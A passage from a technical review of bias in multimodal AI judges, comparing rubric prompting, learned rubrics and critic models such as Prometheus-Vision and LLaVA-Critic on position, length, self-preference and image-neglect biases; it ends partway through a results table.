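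Having the judge choose between two images didn't solve the problem either. Hwang and colleagues generated a second image for each prompt with the same settings, then had GPT-4.1 mini compare the two in both orders. In four of the five kinds of scene, the first set of images initially won no more often than the second, but the first set won more often after the researchers altered it.

These experiments used only overall scores and choices, so they don't show whether separate questions would resist the same changes. A narrow question leaves less room for a general impression of quality to affect the answer, but the judge still answers from the altered image, and the change may affect the detail in question. Running the same test on AlphaGRPO's or LatentUM's reward would settle this. The judges tested are also no longer current. In MM-JudgeBias, where the judge scores text responses, Gemini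 3 Pro's scores changed little when the researchers altered the look of the image, so newer models may also be less vulnerable when judging images.

### Outputs that mix text and images

Some models produce text and pictures in sequence, such as illustrated instructions. A judge then has to check the text against the pictures, the pictures against the prompt, and the pictures against one another, since the same object should look the same from one step to the next. *Interleaved Scene Graphs for Interleaved Text-and-Image Generation Assessment* (2024) extends question-based checking to such outputs. It argues that earlier benchmarks gave only coarse results because they relied on general-purpose judges or traditional metrics.

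There is much less evidence about bias in judgments of sequences that mix text and images. Zou and colleagues measured informativeness bias only in text answers, and Hwang and colleagues altered only single images. MMRB2 includes mixed sequences, but it mainly measures agreement with human choices. Length bias could well return with these sequences, because the model again decides how much to produce. A sequence with more steps and pictures gives the judge more to check, and may also score higher just because it is longer.

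## Do rubrics and checklists reduce bias, or only raise agreement?

Rubrics usually raise a judge's agreement with people by a few percentage points. Researchers have tested their effect on bias much less often. The direct tests found less image neglect and slightly less position bias, but one also found side effects. The evidence on informativeness bias is only indirect, and some of it suggests that a rubric could make it worse.

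### Fixed, per-item and learned rubrics

A fixed rubric, such as the one for image editing in Kumar and colleagues' chain, applies the same criteria to every item in a task. It is easy to use and inspect, but a criterion such as accuracy leaves the judge to determine which facts matter.

With a per-item rubric, a person or a model writes new criteria for each image and question, so the criteria can be specific, such as requiring the answer to give a price of €6. This takes more work, and the rubric is only as good as the writer's reading of the image.

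A learned rubric is a set of criteria that a model writes to explain the choices people made when they labelled preference pairs. The criteria may describe what people value, but they can also turn the labellers' biases into rules.

### How a per-item rubric produces a score

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces rDPO, in which models write a separate rubric for each image and question. Each rubric item has a criterion, a reference (the fact that the response should match) and a weight. The weight is 1 for helpful information, 2 for important information and 3 for information without which the response would be wrong.

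The rubric also divides its items into essential criteria, which cover what the question asks for, and additional criteria, which cover related facts in the image, background knowledge and intermediate steps.

Several frontier models each draft a rubric, and another model call merges the drafts, keeping the items that appear in most of them. If the dataset has a trustworthy human answer, the models receive it and check that it would satisfy every essential criterion. If the dataset's answers are unreliable, the models work without them so that a bad answer can't distort the rubrics.

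The judge then gives the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. It does this three times, and a program takes the median for each criterion and adds up the results:

total = sum of (weight × median score)

In this invented example, the image is a restaurant menu and the question is how much the lentil soup costs. Response A is "€6". Response B is "€6. It's vegan and comes with bread." Response C is "€8. It's vegan and gluten-free and comes with bread."

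| Criterion and reference | Type | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the price: €6 | Essential | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the dietary marks: vegan and gluten-free | Additional | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Says what comes with the soup: bread | Additional | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3 | 5 | 3 |

B mentions only one of the two dietary marks. If the judge gave it 0.5, 1 and 0.5 in the three runs, the median is 0.5, so the one generous score has no effect. B's total is then 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 5.

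C gets the price wrong but ties with A, which answers the question correctly and adds nothing. The total score alone would not prevent a response like C from being the preferred one in a training pair, but rDPO's extra selection rules do. They require the preferred response to have full marks on most of the essential criteria, with at most one half mark among the rest.

### Gains and losses on five benchmarks

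Yu, Hong and colleagues tested the rubrics with two open-weight judges, without further training. The last two benchmarks in the table consist of users' votes between answers from different models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-30B, plain prompt → rubric | Qwen3-VL-32B, plain prompt → rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 75.8% → 82.1% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| VL-RewardBench | 65.5% → 73.5% | 70.7% → 72.5% |
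| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 70.7% → 69.1% | 72.2% → 68.9% |
| VisionArena-Battle | 74.1% → 75.5% | 75.4% → 76.8% |
| WildVision-Battle | 72.5% → 73.9% | 71.8% → 74.0% |
| Average | 71.7% → 74.8% | 73.9% → 75.1% |

With the rubric, the 30B judge's average almost equaled GPT-5.4's 74.9% without one. Asking the judges to reason step by step helped less reliably than the rubric. It lowered the 30B judge's average to 69.2% but raised the 32B judge's to 74.5%, only 0.6 points below its result with the rubric.

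The 30B judge gained most on the two benchmarks where many pairs contain a definite error. It gained only 1.4 points on each of the two sets of user votes, or about 17 of 1,200 pairs, which could be chance.

Both judges did worse on MLLM-as-a-Judge, but the overall figures don't show whether they became more biased. Zou and colleagues found that the more informative answer is usually the right one in that benchmark, so a judge that gave less weight to detail could lose agreement while becoming less biased. The judges might equally have relied more on detail and made more mistakes on pairs where the less informative answer is right. Separate figures for the two kinds of pair would show which happened.

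The gains are also hard to attribute to the rubric format. The references describe the image, and the models that wrote them are probably better at reading images than the judge. The judge can then compare the response with a written fact, as it does with BIRCH's anchor, and may use the image no more than before. It would also help to test the criteria without the references, and to measure the image reliance score with and without the rubric.

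### Learning a rubric from people's choices

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies learned rubrics to generated and edited images. The method changes only the judge's prompt, and about 100 preference pairs are enough to build a rubric. It has four steps:

1. Generate: a model sees a prompt, two images and the label that says which one is better. It explains the preference as a set of separate criteria that a judge could check on one image alone. It writes five such rubrics per pair.
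2. Verify: a second call checks whether each rubric leads to the labelled choice.
3. Refine: if it doesn't, a model revises the rubric up to five times, then discards it if it still fails.
4. Merge: a language model combines the surviving rubrics into one list, which runs from the overall match with the prompt down to fine details. The judge uses this list for every item in the task.

About 87% of the rubrics passed verification on the first attempt, and the process discarded fewer than 4%. Verification is a weak test because it applies each rubric to the pair the model wrote it to explain. If people chose the more ornate of two images, a rubric that favours ornate images would pass.

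The learned rubrics raised agreement for all three judges on all four test sets. The gains ranged from 1.7 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on HPDv3 (a large collection of human choices between generated images), to 6.3 points, for Qwen3-VL-8B on the image-editing part of MMRB2. Small differences are less certain, because Gemini without a rubric scored 76.6% on HPDv3 in one experiment and 75.9% in another.

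A rubric can improve a model's judgments of images even when a different model wrote it. In the second of those experiments, Gemini reached 79.2% with its own rubric and 77.5% with one by Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model. The weaker model's rubric produced about half the improvement that Gemini's own did.

Unlike the rDPO study, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* also measures a bias directly. Each judge saw the HPDv3 pairs in their original order and again with the two images swapped:

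position gap = agreement in the original order − agreement in the swapped order

One version of the method added examples of human preferences, with reasons, to the instructions for writing the rubric. The table shows the results without a rubric, with the ordinary learned rubric, and with this version.

| Judge | Average agreement over both orders | Position gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2% → 70.2% → 85.0% | 34.6 → 31.6 → 10.3 points |
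| GPT-5 | 72.4% → 76.1% → 88.8% | 32.6 → 28.2 → 9.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% → 78.3% → 90.8% | 30.2 → 27.8 → 8.9 points |

The ordinary rubric reduced the gap by only 2.4 to 4.4 points, so roughly nine-tenths of it remained. With the human examples, the gap fell by about 70%. But those examples came from the benchmark's own training data, and they raised agreement much more than the rubric alone did. To separate the effect of the examples from that of the rubric, researchers would have to give the same examples to a judge without a rubric.

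The gap in accuracy between the two orders reveals position bias only if the better image is usually in the same position in the original order. If the better image came first in exactly half of the pairs, a judge that always chose the first image would score 50% in both orders and show no gap. A gap of 34.6 points is possible only if the better image is in the same position in at least two-thirds of the original pairs. Unless it is in that position in every pair, the true bias is larger than the gap.

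A rubric is also an indirect remedy for position bias. Developers can address the bias more directly by running every comparison in both orders and accepting a verdict only when it is the same in both.

### Having the judge write its own criteria

Lee and colleagues tested three changes to the judge's prompt on MM-JudgeBias, the benchmark that removes or alters parts of the input and checks whether the score responds as it should. In one, they described what each score from 1 to 10 means, giving the judge a simple fixed rubric. In another, they told the judge to examine the image, question and response carefully before scoring.

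In the most elaborate version, the judge writes its own rubric. It breaks the question into small requirements and notes which depend on the image. It then checks the response and the image against each requirement and combines the results into a score. The table shows the average over all nine kinds of change, where higher is better.

| Judge | Original prompt | Scores described | Told to check every input | Own rubric |
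|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.609 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

Describing the scores made little difference. Qwen3-VL-8B gained most from writing its own rubric. GPT-5 mini gained no more overall from the rubric than from the plain instruction, and the plain instruction made LLaVA-Critic worse. All three remained far below Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.869 with the original prompt, so the choice of judge mattered more than the prompt.

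The averages hide results that moved in opposite directions. GPT-5 mini's result for a blacked-out image rose from 0.11 with the original prompt to 0.23 with the plain instruction and 0.37 with its own rubric. For an unrelated image, it rose from 0.18 to 0.32 and 0.40. This is direct evidence that the model ignored the image less, and that the rubric helped more than the instruction.

However, GPT-5 mini became worse at penalizing a response to an unrelated question, dropping from 0.995 to 0.852. A judge that scores many small requirements may give such a response credit for a few of them, which would keep the total above the minimum. GPT-5 mini's average for the four harmless changes also fell slightly, from 0.92 to 0.89.

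The drawback was larger for LLaVA-Critic. With its own rubric, its average for the five changes that should lower the score rose from 0.47 to 0.58, but its average for the harmless changes fell from 0.87 to about 0.74. Its scores changed more in general, even where they should have stayed the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between kinds of bias.

The test doesn't fully isolate the rubric's effect, because the same prompt also includes instructions to penalize hallucinations and failures to use the image. Either instruction could have helped without the rubric.

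### When detail earns points

A rubric can build informativeness bias into the scoring rule. In one published example from Yu, Hong and colleagues, the question is how many planes are visible. Response A says three, and Response B says three and correctly names the model of each plane. The rubric gives 3 points for the number and 1 point for each model, so A gets 3 points and B gets 6, although the user asked only for the number.

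Some people would prefer B, and nothing in it is false. The larger problem is that if B had named all three models wrongly, it would have failed the three additional criteria and still tied with A at 3 points. Every weight in rDPO is positive and the lowest mark is 0, so a false detail lowers the score no more than leaving the detail out. If a response invents something that no criterion mentions, the total doesn't change.

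Claim checking has the opposite weakness, since it catches invented details but misses omissions. A judge could use both methods, or the rubric could subtract points for false statements.

The wording of a general rubric can have a similar effect. In the version of Lee and colleagues' prompt that describes the scores, a 5 means that the response lacks depth, detail or precision, while a 9 requires attention to detail. These descriptions give a judge grounds, independent of the image, for scoring the fuller response higher.

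A judge's overall impression of a response can affect the score even on a precise criterion. In another rDPO example, the question is whether a door is open, and one additional criterion concerns a door on the left of the picture. The judge notes that the response doesn't mention this door, but still gives half a mark on that criterion because the response as a whole seems accurate.

In a related study of text answers, *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used rubric scores from gpt-oss-120b to train a small model on medical questions. The model's average answer grew from 1,610 to 4,742 characters. Some of the extra length may have helped meet more criteria, but the rubrics didn't keep the answers short.

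### Missing and unnecessary criteria

A judge that follows a rubric strictly will overlook anything the rubric leaves out. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, call such gaps "dimensional blind spots" and show how they arise in text-only judging. In their example, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. A model wrote the rubric in one go and gave the most weight to covering all the companies. An answer that briefly described Apple and Amazon passed, even though it left out almost every other company.

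To fix this, Fu and colleagues have the model write criteria from the points of view of a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. The new rubric for the NASDAQ question rewards answers that admit the request is impractical and set a narrower scope. On three text benchmarks, this method raised accuracy by 3.1 to 16.4 points over the best alternative they tested. These gains show that agreement rose, but they don't show whether bias fell.

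The same mistake is easy to make with images. In the park bench example, a rubric writer who assumed the question had an answer might make "gives the name of the park" an essential criterion, and the judge would then reward the invented name.

A rubric can also lead a judge to neglect the image. Criteria such as clear structure, helpful tone and sound reasoning can often be scored from the text alone, and if they carry most of the weight, a judge can apply most of the rubric faithfully without looking at the image. Developers could check for this by adding up the weight of the criteria that require the image.

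Adding more criteria does not always improve grading. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of grading text by comparing their scores with experts' scores on four sets of tasks, including essays and biology questions. Putting the whole rubric in one prompt reduced the grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline judges. Splitting the rubric into a tree of separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods.

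A 2026 survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describes a similar limit. Detailed rubrics helped with reasoning tasks but did harm in coding tasks when they introduced irrelevant criteria.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on image generation, where narrow questions about counts and positions worked better than broad ones. The difference may come from the task, since a judge can check whether a picture contains two red cups without considering the rest of the picture, but can't assess an argument's quality without considering how its parts fit together.

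### Self-preference and order effects

For self-preference under a rubric, the best evidence comes from text-only judges. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, chose criteria that a program can check, such as whether a response contains no commas or whether code passes a given test. They looked only at criteria that a response had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

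self-preference ratio = error rate on the judge's own responses / error rate on responses from unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding tests, most of the 12 judges scored significantly above 1, and GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the individual criteria, but its few mistakes were far more likely to be in its own favour. The ratios for simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, were much closer to 1, and only two judges showed a significant effect.

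The coding result may come from missed errors rather than favouritism in the ordinary sense. A model that writes faulty code probably failed to detect the fault, and it may miss the fault as a judge for the same reason. Either way, a developer comparing models will see the judge's own model rated too highly.

Self-preference was much weaker with rubrics than in pairwise judging, but about the same as when a judge gave a single response one overall score. The improvement therefore seems to come from judging each response alone rather than from the rubric. On a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that subtract points were especially vulnerable, which is a drawback of using them to penalize false details.

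Rubrics also create a new kind of order effect. Even when a judge scores one response at a time, the order of the rubric's score descriptions can affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) gave six text judges a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5, and rearranged the descriptions so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%, whereas GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. GPT-OSS-120B was almost even.

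When a prompt contained several criteria, their order also affected the scores. Reordering the criteria changed which response scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts. This matters for anyone who uses the scores to choose the best response or build preference pairs.

The remedy is to average the scores over several random orders of the criteria. Xu and colleagues found that three orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit of ten. Averaging improved agreement with human scores mainly for strongly biased judges. rDPO's three runs could provide this averaging without extra runs if each listed the criteria in a different order. Researchers would still need to test whether multimodal judges have the same bias and whether averaging would correct it.

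### When the rubric writer misreads the image

A mistake in a reference affects every response that the judge scores with that rubric. rDPO's scoring prompt tells the judge to treat the rubric as its only standard, even if the judge reads the image correctly and the rubric is wrong. If the menu in the invented example said €8 and the rubric writer misread it as €6, C would lose its three essential points even though its answer was correct.

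Merging several models' drafts removes a misreading that only one of them made. It can't help if most of them share the misreading, and may even make it look better supported. Showing the models a trustworthy human answer is a stronger safeguard, but that answer usually covers only what the question asked, so any criteria beyond it still depend on the models' own reading of the image.

One of the published rDPO examples shows how a doubtful inference can decide a comparison. The question is which dating app was most popular in Mexico in 2021, and both responses correctly read "Tinder" and 48% from the chart. A small Spanish flag appears in a toolbar beside the chart, and the rubric gives a point for noting that the data may be about Spain, though the flag may only indicate the language of the page. The response that mentions the flag wins 4 to 3.5, and it would have lost without that criterion.

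## What did the first open critic models achieve?

Rubrics and the other prompting methods leave the judge's weights unchanged, whereas developers train critic models specifically to judge. Two projects from 2024 established this approach for models anyone can download. Prometheus-Vision scores single responses against a rubric, and LLaVA-Critic can score a response or choose between two.

Both projects aimed to replace OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which cost money to use and which outsiders cannot inspect. The new critics agreed with people considerably better than the models they started from. Reducing bias was a minor goal, and in a later bias test all four critics scored below the average judge.

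### Prometheus-Vision

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *PROMETHEUS-VISION*, wrote 50 rubrics by hand as examples. GPT-4V generated the rest of the training data in three steps:

1. It wrote 15,000 rubrics, three for each of 5,000 images. One criterion of this kind asks whether a response understands a parody of the Mona Lisa and compares it with the original.
2. It wrote two instructions for each rubric, along with a reference answer that would earn the top score of 5.
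3. It wrote five responses to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score.

This produced 150,000 scored responses, 30,000 for each score. GPT-4V wrote each response to match a target score, rather than grading existing responses. It was also instructed to keep each response as long as the reference answer, so a model trained on this data could not learn that longer responses score higher. However, a response written to earn a 2 might deserve a 3, and deliberate faults may be easier to notice than the mistakes models usually make.

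The critic receives the image, the instruction, the response, the reference answer and a rubric that describes each score. It writes feedback, then gives a score from 1 to 5.

The base models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. Lee, Kim and colleagues froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. Training could therefore change only what the language model received from the image.

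### LLaVA-Critic

*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used real responses from a range of models and took most of its verdicts from GPT-4o or GPT-4V.

| Training data | Samples | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses | 72,782 | GPT-4o |
| Pairs with a clear difference in quality | 20,000 | GPT-4V's ratings |
| Pairs with equal ratings | 5,000 | GPT-4V's ratings |
| Pairs from the LLaVA-RLHF dataset | 9,400 | Human annotators |
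| Pairs from the RLHF-V dataset | 5,700 | People who had corrected one response |

People supplied only about 13% of the verdicts. GPT-4o wrote the reasons for every sample, including those where the verdict was already fixed. In those cases, it had to justify the given verdict even if it would have chosen a different response.

The criteria for single responses came from seven benchmarks that already used GPT models as judges. For pairs of responses, the researchers wrote 30 prompt templates. The critic receives the image, the question, one or two responses, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It gives a score or a preference, with reasons.

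The main base models were LLaVA-OneVision with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with the standard objective for language models:

loss = −Σ log P(next token | image, prompt, earlier tokens)

The sum covers the tokens (words or parts of words) of both the verdict and the reasons. The loss falls as the critic assigns higher probability to the text in the training data. This objective doesn't check the text against the image, so it trains the critic to reproduce GPT-4o's false reasons as well as its true ones. Most of the loss comes from the reasons because they contain many more tokens than the verdict.

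### Agreement with people

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested their 13B critic on 45 items, using scores from nine human annotators. Its scores correlated at 0.674 with the human scores, compared with 0.771 for GPT-4V. With so few items, the critic's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.81.

GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.734 without seeing the images. It received a LLaVA-1.5 caption in place of each image, plus the same kind of reference answer. A high correlation in this test doesn't show that a judge uses the image, because the reference answer contains much of the relevant visual information.

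Xiong and colleagues compared LLaVA-Critic and Prometheus-Vision on Chen and colleagues' MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. They also trained a version of LLaVA-Critic from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the smaller of Prometheus-Vision's two base models.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Agreement on pairs, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 0.158 | 57.6% |
| Prometheus-Vision-7B | 0.213 | Could not follow the prompt |
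| LLaVA-Critic on LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.228 | 65.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, untrained | 0.151 | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.314 | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B, untrained | 0.287 | 70.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.393 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.439 | 73.6% |

The two critics' correlations with human scores were almost equal when they used the same base model, so most of LLaVA-Critic-7B's advantage over Prometheus-Vision in scoring single responses came with the newer base model. Critic training raised the 7B OneVision model's agreement on pairs by 13.9 points, but the 72B model's by only 1.4.

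On 2,000 user votes from WildVision Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, LLaVA-Critic-72B agreed with 73.6% of the votes when ties were left out, about the same as GPT-4o's 73.4%. LLaVA-Critic-7B reached 72.2%, up from 64.0% before training.

These gains in agreement are real, but they are weak evidence about informativeness bias. A judge that always chose the more informative answer would score 68% on Zou and colleagues' corrected version of the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, close to LLaVA-Critic-7B's score with the original labels.

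### Tests for length bias and self-preference

Lee, Kim and colleagues checked their critic model, Prometheus-Vision, for length bias. They grouped GPT-4V's responses by the score Prometheus-Vision gave them and compared the lengths. Higher-scoring responses were not consistently longer, so they concluded that the critic had no length bias.

This is weak evidence, because the check doesn't control for quality. If the longer responses also contained more mistakes, a critic could add points for length and subtract them for the mistakes, leaving no visible pattern. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) uses a stricter test. It pairs long correct responses with short incorrect ones and the reverse, so a judge that favours length will fail when the incorrect response is longer. In the hardest cases, the correct response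 gives only the final answer and the incorrect one gives a full chain of reasoning.

To check for self-preference, Lee, Kim and colleagues compared the average scores their critic gave five models. On one benchmark, the critic gave its own base model, LLaVA-1.5, the lowest average score. But LLaVA-1.5 may have written worse responses, so the critic could still have overrated them.

The critic gave its highest scores to GPT-4V, which had written the critic's training data. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the critic was biased or GPT-4V was the best model. GPT-4V's scores could also be high because it wrote the reference answers for these benchmarks. Its responses would resemble those answers, and even an unbiased judge might score such responses higher.

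The LLaVA-Critic paper reports no test of length bias or self-preference. In *Judging the Judges: Can Large Vision-Language Models Fairly Evaluate Chart Comprehension and Reasoning?*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) independently compared 13 small open models as judges of answers and captions about charts. LLaVA-Critic-7B was the most accurate, choosing the same response as the reference judges in 77% to 80% of pairs. It also had the highest length bias, scoring 76.4 on a measure of whether a judge's wrong choices are related to answer length.

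The reference judges were GPT-4o and the largest LLaVA-Critic, not people. A choice counted as wrong if it differed from their verdicts, so any length bias that LLaVA-Critic-7B shared with them would not count as an error. The base model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, was not among the 13 models, so the study can't show whether critic training caused the length bias or the base model already had it.

### What a critic can inherit from its teacher

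A critic trained on another model's verdicts can also learn that model's biases. Suppose the teacher model mislabels 100 out of 1,000 pairs of responses. If its mistakes are random, about 50 favour the longer response and 50 the shorter one, so they don't train the critic to prefer either length. If 80 of them favour the longer response, the critic can lower its training loss by favouring length too, because the loss measures agreement with the teacher's labels, whether or not they are correct.

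There is good evidence that the teachers were biased. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4V tends to prefer longer answers. *Flex-Judge* (2025) contrasts this with its own critic, whose length preferences are closer to those of people. Zou and colleagues found a large informativeness bias in GPT-4o. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, adds indirect evidence from GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. The smaller model favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than human annotators did, compared with an average of 4.7 points for all judges.

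LLaVA-Critic's training data could also pass on a preference for detail to the critic. In one published example, a caption that correctly describes a small train with four red cars in a park receives 85 points, with a recommendation to mention the building and wooden fence behind the train. That criticism is reasonable because the user had asked for the specifics in the image. But some of the scoring prompts list level of detail as a general criterion, which would train the critic to favor more detailed responses in other cases too.

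LLaVA-Critic could pick up a length bias from its training data more easily than Prometheus-Vision could. GPT-4V wrote Prometheus-Vision's training responses to the same length regardless of score, which should have prevented the critic from learning a simple preference for length. LLaVA-Critic learned from GPT-4o's verdicts on real responses of varying length. Inheriting a bias from GPT-4o would explain its high length bias on charts, but the bias could equally have come from the base model.

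The human labels in LLaVA-Critic's data probably did little to counteract GPT-4o's influence. They appear only in the pairwise part. When Xiong and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the single-response part alone, its agreement on pairs rose from 55.0% to 66.4%. With the full data, it reached only 68.9%, so most of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4o.

A critic may also inherit preferences from its base model. Koyama and colleagues had 12 models score one another's image captions, then adjusted for each judge's strictness and each writer's average quality. All 12 tended to overrate their own captions, including GPT-4o, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions by other models in the LLaVA family. They suggest that shared connectors and overlapping training data are the cause, but they did not test this by changing either. They studied the models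 before any critic training, so it is unknown whether these preferences survive that training.

Critic models may plausibly inherit their teachers' biases, but none of these studies tested this directly. To do so, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same responses, using verdicts from a different teacher for each copy and including people among the teachers, and then measure each copy's bias. If the copies' biases resembled those of their teachers, the verdicts would be the likely cause.

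### The later bias test

The MM-JudgeBias benchmark included all four critics. It checks whether a judge's score falls when it should and otherwise stays the same. Higher values are better in every row.

| Change to the input | Prometheus-Vision 7B | Prometheus-Vision 13B | LLaVA-Critic 7B | LLaVA-Critic 72B | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image blacked out | 0.167 | 0.163 | 0.238 | 0.147 | 0.287 |
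| Question deleted | 0.242 | 0.340 | 0.266 | 0.121 | 0.317 |
| Both missing | 0.246 | 0.362 | 0.420 | 0.373 | 0.547 |
| Unrelated question | 0.869 | 0.890 | 0.958 | 0.989 | 0.976 |
| Unrelated image | 0.165 | 0.166 | 0.452 | 0.250 | 0.516 |
| Average of the four harmless changes | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.872 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Average of all nine | 0.540 | 0.563 | 0.647 | 0.628 | 0.679 |

The Prometheus-Vision models score only about 0.1 above the 0.444 that a judge would get by giving every response the same rating, although their ratings correlated highly with human ratings in the original paper.

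Part of the difference may come from the format. Prometheus-Vision learned to score from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer. In MM-JudgeBias, the judge sees only the question, image and response, and scores from 1 to 10, so Prometheus-Vision had to check the image without a reference answer to help it.

Prometheus-Vision's scores were also erratic. Lee, Park and Im ran each test three times and report a variance between runs of 2.4 for both model sizes, the highest of any judge. This is a typical deviation of about 1.5 points. By a rough calculation, two scores for the same input would then differ by 1.7 points on average, and half of the differences would be drops. For a response that first scored 6 or 7, these random drops alone would give a result of about 0.15 to 0.17. The models' results for a missing or unrelated image were 0.163 to 0.167, so they may not have reacted to the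 image at all.

LLaVA-Critic gave almost identical scores in every run, so chance cannot explain its results. An unrelated image affected the 7B LLaVA-Critic model far more than it affected either Prometheus-Vision model, but less than it affected the average judge.

LLaVA-Critic-7B also rarely flagged responses that were impossible to judge. When Lee, Park and Im allowed judges to answer "N/A", it did so in only 20% of cases where both the question and the image were missing, far less often than GPT-5 mini. One likely reason is that LLaVA-Critic's training samples all ended in a score or a preference, so none showed a judge declining to answer.

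### Why the larger LLaVA-Critic did worse

LLaVA-Critic-72B had the best average of any judge on the four harmless changes, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's 0.926, but it was worse than the 7B model at noticing a missing or unrelated image. Both results could occur because its scores change less.

Take a response that originally scored 8, so that the largest possible change is seven points. The published averages then correspond to the following changes in score:

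| Change to the input | LLaVA-Critic-7B | LLaVA-Critic-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Look of the image altered | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Image blacked out | 1.7 points | 1.0 points |
| Unrelated image | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

The larger model's scores changed a little more than half as much as the smaller one's in each case. This helps when the score should stay the same and hurts when it should fall. The two models had about the same ratio between the score change for a missing or wrong image and the change for a harmless alteration. The 72B model's steadier scores are therefore not evidence that it can better distinguish changes that matter from those that don't.

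LLaVA-Critic-72B's scores were also closer together in general, with a variance between samples of 2.6, compared with 6.1 for the 7B model. But it lowered its scores almost as far as possible when the question was unrelated to the response, so it could use the whole scale when the text alone revealed the problem.

A larger language model may be better at judging from the text whether a response is plausible, and so need the image less. The 72B critic may also have learned to judge more like GPT-4o, since its scores were closer to GPT-4o's in Xiong and colleagues' tests. GPT-4.1 mini, another OpenAI model, scored similarly, with 0.049 for a missing image and an average of 0.911 for harmless changes. However, GPT-4o itself was not in the benchmark, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is not a critic model, scored only 0.082 for a missing image. The pattern is too common among judges to be good evidence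 that the critic inherited it from GPT-4o.

### Did critic training reduce the bias?

Lee, Park and Im write that critic training left most of the bias in place, and their results support this. They also write that the critics were more reliable than one would expect from their base models, but this is only an expectation, because the 26 models they tested did not include those base models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision.

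Comparisons with other models give the expectation some support for LLaVA-Critic. The 7B critic, built on a 2024 base model, scored higher than several newer general-purpose models, including InternVL3.5-14B (0.596) and Qwen2.5-VL-72B (0.566). The comparisons give less support for Prometheus-Vision, whose 7B version scored 0.540, almost the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.539). But the models differ in much more than critic training, so these comparisons cannot replace a test of the base models.

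That test would be easy to run, since the weights of both base models are public and the benchmark is small. Its results should separate the two groups of changes, because training that made LLaVA-OneVision's scores more stable could raise its overall average even if the model became no better at using the image.

Newer general-purpose models have since overtaken both critics on this benchmark. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, is an open model about the same size as LLaVA-Critic-7B. Developers still use LLaVA-Critic as a source of training rewards, but critic training has changed. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* notes that earlier multimodal judges relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which both projects used to teach their critics to imitate a teacher model's text. Some later critics learn by reinforcement learning instead, with rewards for reaching the right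 verdict.

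## Does training aimed at a particular bias work better?

LLaVA-Critic and Prometheus-Vision were trained on a broad mix of verdicts and kept most of their bias. Several later projects instead target one bias by changing the training pairs or the reward. The resulting judges usually improve on that bias, but it is harder to show that they improve more than they would have with ordinary training. The best evidence concerns reliance on text. Almost nothing is known about whether the benefits extend to other biases.

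### Reinforcement learning on ordinary pairs

A fair test of targeted training needs a baseline that uses similar techniques without a target. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, provide one. They took about 40,000 response pairs from LLaVA-Critic's training data and discarded the reasons that GPT models had written, keeping only the preference labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then had to reason in its own words and choose a response or declare a tie. It received this reward:

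reward = 0.9 × (1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × (1 if the format is correct, otherwise 0)

The table compares the result with other ways of training the same model. MM-RLHF is another benchmark of preference pairs.

| Training | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitating the GPT verdicts and reasons | 51.9% | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, format reward only | 55.6% | 69.6% |
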